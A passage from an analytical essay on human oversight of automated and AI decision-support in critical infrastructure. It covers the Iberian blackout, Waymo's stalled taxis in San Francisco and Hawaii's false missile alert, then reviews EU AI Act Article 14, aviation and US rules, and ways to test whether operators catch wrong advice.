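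The automatic defences also failed to stop the collapse in Spain and Portugal. Both countries had equipment, much like that in Texas, that disconnects customers when frequency falls. It acted, but the collapse was caused by high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further by lightening the load on the lines. An operator who had learned from Texas, where disconnecting customers worked, might therefore have made things worse in Spain.

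People had more influence in the preceding hours. The panel traces the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. Later, power flows across the grid began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations with agreed measures, which worked but also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. The panel's findings include several decisions that set up the collapse, on very different timescales:

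| Decision or condition | Who could have changed it | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to reconnect shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Grid operators | Minutes |
| How to calm the oscillations without raising voltage as much | Grid operators | Minutes, or earlier by changing the agreed measures |
| Whether conventional power stations absorbed as much reactive power as they should | Power companies, and grid operators if they could see the shortfall | Hours |
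| Whether wind and solar plants responded to voltage | Regulators and plant owners | Years |
| How close normal voltage could come to the level at which generators disconnect | Regulators | Years |

The shunt reactors gave operators their most direct chance to help. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down, according to Power Magazine. They had to switch reactors by hand and no longer had time to reconnect them. By the earlier formula, the last time to decide had passed before the first generators disconnected.

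Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, disputes the importance of the reactors. It argues in *Red Electrica presents report incident 28 April and proposes recommendations* (2025) that they worked correctly, and that such static equipment cannot replace generators that continuously adjust to voltage. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the technical point is sound. Extra reactors would have lowered the starting voltage and left more room for it to rise, though perhaps not enough to stop the cascade. Connecting them too early could also have made the voltage too low during the next oscillation.

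According to pv magazine, the panel found that the operators faced this choice without a real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. They also had little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, and Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440. Portugal's upper limit was 420.

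The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* describes the conditions as challenging but says they should have been manageable. It places responsibility on the processes and rules that should have prepared the system for such a day. This seems fairer than blaming whoever was on shift, since most of the conditions in the table were beyond that person's control.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests at once

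A power failure in San Francisco began at about 1:09 p.m. on Saturday, 20 December 2025, and affected some 130,000 customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless taxis standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, then suspended its service. About 21,000 people still had no power on Sunday morning.

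Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what happened. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask for confirmation that their plan is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and in some cases the slow replies added to the congestion.

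Waymo blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. It says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It does not say how many cars stalled, how long they waited or how many staff were answering, so its account is enough to show that the backlog contributed, but not how much. The company also has an interest in stressing the other causes.

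An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, 400 cars each send a request once every two hours, or about three requests a minute in total, and the staff are idle most of the time.

Now the traffic lights fail. Every moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at half of them, or once every ten minutes. The 400 cars would make 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer. Cars start to queue, and because a stopped car makes no new requests, the queue grows only until the cars still moving make 20 requests a minute. That takes 200 moving cars, which leaves the other 200 standing in the street:

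stopped cars = all cars − (answers per minute × minutes between a moving car's requests)

| Cars in the area | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Cars stopped | Average time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 5 | About half a minute |
| 400 | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Above 200 cars, every extra car adds one more to the queue. A company could therefore test its human checks with 100 cars, find they worked well, and run into serious trouble with 400. The average number of requests is a poor guide to staffing because a power cut causes all the cars to send requests at the same time.

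Doubling the staff would clear most of the queue for 400 cars, but the company would have to pay people to wait for rare emergencies. It would be cheaper to have the cars send fewer requests. If they sent one at only one dark signal in eight, they would make ten requests a minute, half of what the original staff could answer. Waymo took a similar approach and began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

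A person could also confirm the power cut once for the whole fleet instead of checking each junction. This uses human judgement where it adds information, since a person can have a report from the electricity company that a single car lacks. However, a wrong instruction would then affect every car. Waymo has not published how often its staff rejected a car's plan, and without that figure it is not possible to judge whether the individual checks were worth the delay.

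Stopping to wait for an answer is usually safe for one car, but 200 stopped cars can block buses and fire engines. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in groups. A car that pulled over by itself after a minute without an answer would do less harm, provided it could find a space.

Grid operators could face the same problem if software needed their approval for each of 50 remedies after a storm. At three minutes per approval, one operator would need two and a half hours.

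### Hawaii, 2018: 38 minutes to correct a mistake

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a missile drill as the night shift handed over to the day shift. An employee thought the threat was real and sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state. The alert told people to seek immediate shelter and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

MPR News' *Hawaii worker thought missile alert real* (2018) gives most of the times:

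| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The agency sends the alert |
| 8:09 | It tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | It posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the correction, delayed because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system itself |

The agency knew of the mistake within two minutes, so it took at least 36 of the 38 minutes to tell the public. People also could not easily find out for themselves. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports that many 911 calls did not connect.

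The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated the alert. Its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, says the "primary human error" was the employee's failure to hear or understand that this was an exercise. But his colleagues understood that it was a drill, and the failures around him turned his misunderstanding into a public alarm.

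| Kind of failure | What went wrong | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The employee took the drill for a real attack | Sending the alert |
| Judgement | The two shift supervisors misunderstood each other, so the drill ran without enough supervision | Sending the alert |
| Procedure | The recorded drill script contained the words "this is not a drill" | Sending the alert |
| Procedure | One person could send a missile alert without a second officer's confirmation | Sending the alert |
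| Interface | The software offered real and test alerts in the same place, with the same general request to confirm | Sending the alert, though probably not in this case |
| Interface and procedure | The agency had no correction ready to send and no plan for a false alert | The 38-minute delay |

The interface was poorly designed and received much of the early blame, but a clearer menu would not have stopped this employee, because he clicked the item he meant to click. Asking "Are you sure?" catches accidental clicks, but correcting his mistake required a person or system with different information.

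Afterwards the agency required two people to activate or verify both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The case for a second person is stronger here than in Skitka's experiment, because the agency could require the second officer to check with the military before confirming. This would add some delay to a genuine warning, when people may have only minutes to find shelter.

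Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that the FCC also advised agencies not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" in exercises. That change is easy to make, but a prepared correction would have done more to shorten the delay. Someone would have to confirm the correction with the military before sending it, because a false all-clear during a real attack could be deadly. In this case, the US Pacific Command had quickly verified that there was no threat, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

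### What better decision support could have changed

| Case | Time in which people could act | Support that might have helped | What it would have left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | About an hour after the first main line failed | A separate alarm for the alarm system, and a shared map of the grid | Overgrown trees, and too few remote switches for disconnecting customers |
| Texas | Minutes | An accurate list of gas facilities to exempt | The shortage of generation |
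| Iberia | Minutes to hours, but not the last 21 seconds | A display of missing reactive power, and automatic switching of reactors | Generators that did not adjust to voltage, and the narrow safety margin |
| San Francisco | Minutes per car | News of the power cut sent to every car | Congestion caused by the dark signals |
| Hawaii | Seconds to send, 38 minutes to correct | A prepared correction, and a check with the military | Confusion between the shifts |

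The cheapest of these would have been the alarm to warn operators that the alarm system had failed. The software could have sent itself a test event every minute, and a separate device could have sounded a buzzer if no alarm followed. FirstEnergy's operators would then have learned of the fault at about 14:15, which was 50 minutes before the first main line failed, instead of at 15:42. They could have started checking the measurements by hand and taken the telephone calls more seriously.

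Software that recommends actions would have helped in fewer of these cases. It might have suggested disconnecting customers in Ohio, where nobody tried it, or advised Spanish operators to reconnect reactors sooner. But the Texas operators already knew what to do, and Hawaii's officials knew within two minutes that they had to correct the alert but lacked a quick way to do it. Recommendations also depend on the software's data. Software connected to MISO's faulty model in 2003 could have treated a disconnected line as still carrying power, giving the operators one more reason to disbelieve the people on the telephone.

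## What the rules require of the human, and whether the evidence supports them

After its false missile alert, Hawaii's emergency agency required a second person to approve every alert. The European Union's AI Act more broadly requires that people be able to oversee any AI system it classifies as high-risk. Like most such rules, it gives more detail on what overseers should be able to do than on how to check that they can do it.

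### Article 14, clause by clause

The amended law, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, puts most of the responsibility on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the risks, the context and how much the system does by itself. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 then requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. (TenneT built GridOptions for its own operators, so it would have both roles if the Act covered the tool.)

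Article 14 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Clause (a) requires the human to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. Training can provide much of the understanding. Monitoring is harder, because people get worse at catching software failures when the software behaves steadily and they have other work to do.

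Under clause (b), the human is to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias reduced only one of their two kinds of error. The clause also covers only relying too much on the system, not rejecting sound advice, as controllers did in the MUFASA trial.

Clause (c) requires the human to interpret the output correctly. Showing the right information may not be enough, since Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed a model's advice about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high.

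Under clause (d), the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. An advisory tool meets this condition almost automatically because the operator can ignore its advice, though there is not always enough time left to find another remedy.

Clause (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This is easy for a forecast, which the operator can close. It is harder where stopping itself causes problems, as it did when driverless taxis stood still in San Francisco.

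The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so a water or electricity company can rely on one person.

### Which infrastructure tools count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can qualify, including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A separate entry covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch, like the tools in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials.

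For infrastructure, most of the uncertainty is about the term "safety component". The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The organisation using it must also have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

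The European Commission gives these examples for electricity:

| What the AI does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage | No |
| Forecasts demand | No |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No |

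The first two are hard to tell apart, since an operator usually checks an anomaly to make a decision about the grid. The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also incomplete, because a missed warning could contribute to an outage, as FirstEnergy's alarm failure did in 2003. The Commission argues that the tool is one precaution among several, that it only adds to the operator's options, and that a false warning would not cause an outage.

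According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, having a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or where it is used. This principle is sensible but in tension with the outage example, where the Commission relies partly on an operator making the decision.

GridOptions would probably fall outside the category, since McCann FitzGerald reports that the draft guidelines exclude tools that only support or optimise operations. There is a case for including it, because its plans are meant to prevent overloads. Excluding such tools would be odd, because clause (b) highlights the risk from systems that give people recommendations, yet many of the infrastructure tools that do this would not have to comply with it. The guidelines will not be legally binding even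 when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. McCann FitzGerald says that systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A control room could therefore keep an old tool for years without meeting Article 14, while its replacement would have to comply.

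### Aviation and rail

The Act covers AI in air traffic control and railways through its provisions for products that already have their own safety laws, not through Annex III. The new duties for these products start in August 2028, but Article 14 will not apply to them directly. EU regulators must take Article 14's requirements into account when they write new rules under aviation and rail law, so what a controller or dispatcher must be able to do will depend mainly on those rules.

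Aviation is further along. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how it shares work and authority with people:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Provides information (1A) or helps the person choose an action (1B) | The person |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Carries out tasks the person has directed (2A), or works with the person towards a shared goal (2B) | The person at 2A, partly shared at 2B |
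| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it (3A) or not (3B) | Mostly or entirely the system |

An advisory to turn an aircraft 10 degrees would be level 1B, because the controller still decides and gives the instruction. The levels are useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for, but a low level does not mean a low risk, because a controller who follows bad level 1 advice can put aircraft in conflict.

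In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, building on its earlier guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. They cover software assurance, human factors and ethics. Making human factors part of approval is more demanding than warning the overseer about bias, though how much more depends on what evidence regulators accept.

As a precedent, European certification rules for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to show that trained crews can use the cockpit equipment to do their tasks safely, including in combination with other equipment. Such a demonstration is reliable only for the failures it tests, as Boeing's incomplete simulator tests for the 737 MAX showed.

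### American guidance and inventories

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for infrastructure. In December 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary guidance with Australian and other partners on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Under the guidance, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a given task, set up governance, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. They should also avoid using language models to make safety decisions.

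NERC, the North American grid reliability body, has examined AI in real-time operations in a non-binding white paper. NERC's binding standards require grid operators to be certified and companies to verify, at least once, that each operator can perform the real-time tasks the company has identified as important for reliability. The standards do not require companies to include judging an AI's advice among those tasks, but a company that includes it must verify that its operators can do it.

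On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. The order's definition of AI includes software that only makes predictions or recommendations, so it would cover many tools that the EU's draft guidelines leave out. The order is so far an inquiry, though press reports call it an audit. The commission will compare the policies with common AI governance frameworks, which does not involve testing anyone in a control room. Utilities must also report twice a year, and the results will inform later regulation, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

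In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar but more specific review, which would cover the level of human oversight of each AI system, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A utility could answer "a human approves every action" whether its check is well designed or useless. The regulator would learn more from the share of recommendations that staff reject and how often they were right to do so.

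### Who has to show that operators can do it

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. They must document their oversight measures and test the system, but the Act does not explicitly require a trial in which operators face the system's mistakes.

| Requirement | Must anyone demonstrate that operators can meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI Act: understand and monitor the system | The provider must document how the design supports this, but need not measure how many failures operators catch |
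| AI Act: remain aware of automation bias | No measured reduction in errors is necessary |
| AI Act: interpret the output | The provider must supply suitable information and tools, but need not test operators' interpretations |
| AI Act: override or stop the system | The provider must show that the control exists, but not that operators would use it correctly and in time |
| European aeroplane certification: use cockpit equipment safely | Yes, the manufacturer must |
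| NERC: perform real-time reliability tasks | Yes, the company must, but not specifically for judging AI advice |
| CISA guidance | No, it is voluntary |
| New York's order | No, utilities report their uses and policies |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests of compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but not whether an operator would press the button after the software had been right every day for six months. Experiments can come closer to showing this, but they cost far more, and a provider that assesses itself has little reason to choose them.

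Dividing the duties between two companies makes enforcement harder. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias. If a provider trained operators well but the deployer then doubled the number of recommendations each had to approve per hour, the operators would still be aware of the bias but would have half as long to check each recommendation.

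Sharma and Pursiainen point to a technical specification from the standards body ISO that covers handing control from a machine to a person and verifying that the system stays controllable. It could help fill the gap, but compliance with ISO standards is generally voluntary.

### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they are assigned. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

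Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the case. This would shift the burden of proof from the operator who has to catch the system's mistakes to the organisation that wants to use it.

Green's first point applies less well to control rooms than to the government decisions he studied, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge may wait years for feedback, while grid operators can often test an action beforehand and controllers soon see its effect. For rare failures and fast decisions, though, the evidence is much closer to Green's view.

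The second point applies equally to infrastructure. Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct MCAS helped a design fault in the 737 MAX pass certification, and the human check then failed to catch the fault.

### Designing oversight that can be tested

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and propose a framework for designing it well. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. People can achieve this by taking over when the AI fails, by detecting its errors or, most demandingly, by relying on it when it is right and intervening when it is wrong. This last role takes into account the risk that people themselves add, such as overriding the AI when it is right. Article 14 leaves that risk out.

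The framework breaks the overseer's job into conditions that can be checked separately. To notice a problem, the overseer must have the right information, detect the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To act on it, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available. FirstEnergy's operators lacked the information, while the Tupolev copilot at Überlingen interpreted the situation correctly but lacked the authority to act.

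Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to air traffic control and divide oversight into three layers:

| Layer | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Accept, change or override a recommendation, ask someone else to verify it, or switch off a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, engineers and developers | Look for patterns of error in the logs, replay incidents and correct the software |
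| Compliance | Safety and audit staff | Check the records against regulations, and suspend a system if necessary |

The systemic layer is the most useful addition. A controller who gets one bad trajectory prediction can only reject it, but engineers who log the wind estimates behind every prediction may find that the software is wrong whenever the wind changes quickly. They can then fix the cause without the controller's deadline of a few minutes. The exercise also identified two ways the real-time layer could fail: unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor, and too much work for the controller.

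The example doesn't fully answer Green, though. Specialists filled in a template, and no controllers took part in a test. Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, but give no data. They also say that changed systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before going into use. That is good evidence against frequent software faults, but if the software makes no serious mistake, the simulation doesn't show whether controllers would have caught one.

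A direct way to test operators is to insert wrong advisories into simulator sessions and count how many they reject. If operators catch 90% of wrong advisories, the chance that they catch 29 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5%. Rejecting all 29 would therefore be reasonable evidence that they catch at least 90%, provided that the advisories are independent and typical of the software's real mistakes. Showing that they catch at least 99% would take 299 rejections in a row. A control room with eight operators could collect 29 results in four months by giving each operator one wrong advisory a month.

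The same sessions should also include correct advisories, to measure how often operators reject them and what they do instead. Otherwise a control room could get a perfect score by rejecting every advisory. The employer would need to repeat the test after major changes to the software, and again after a year or two of use, because operators who pass in the first month are probably still checking carefully.
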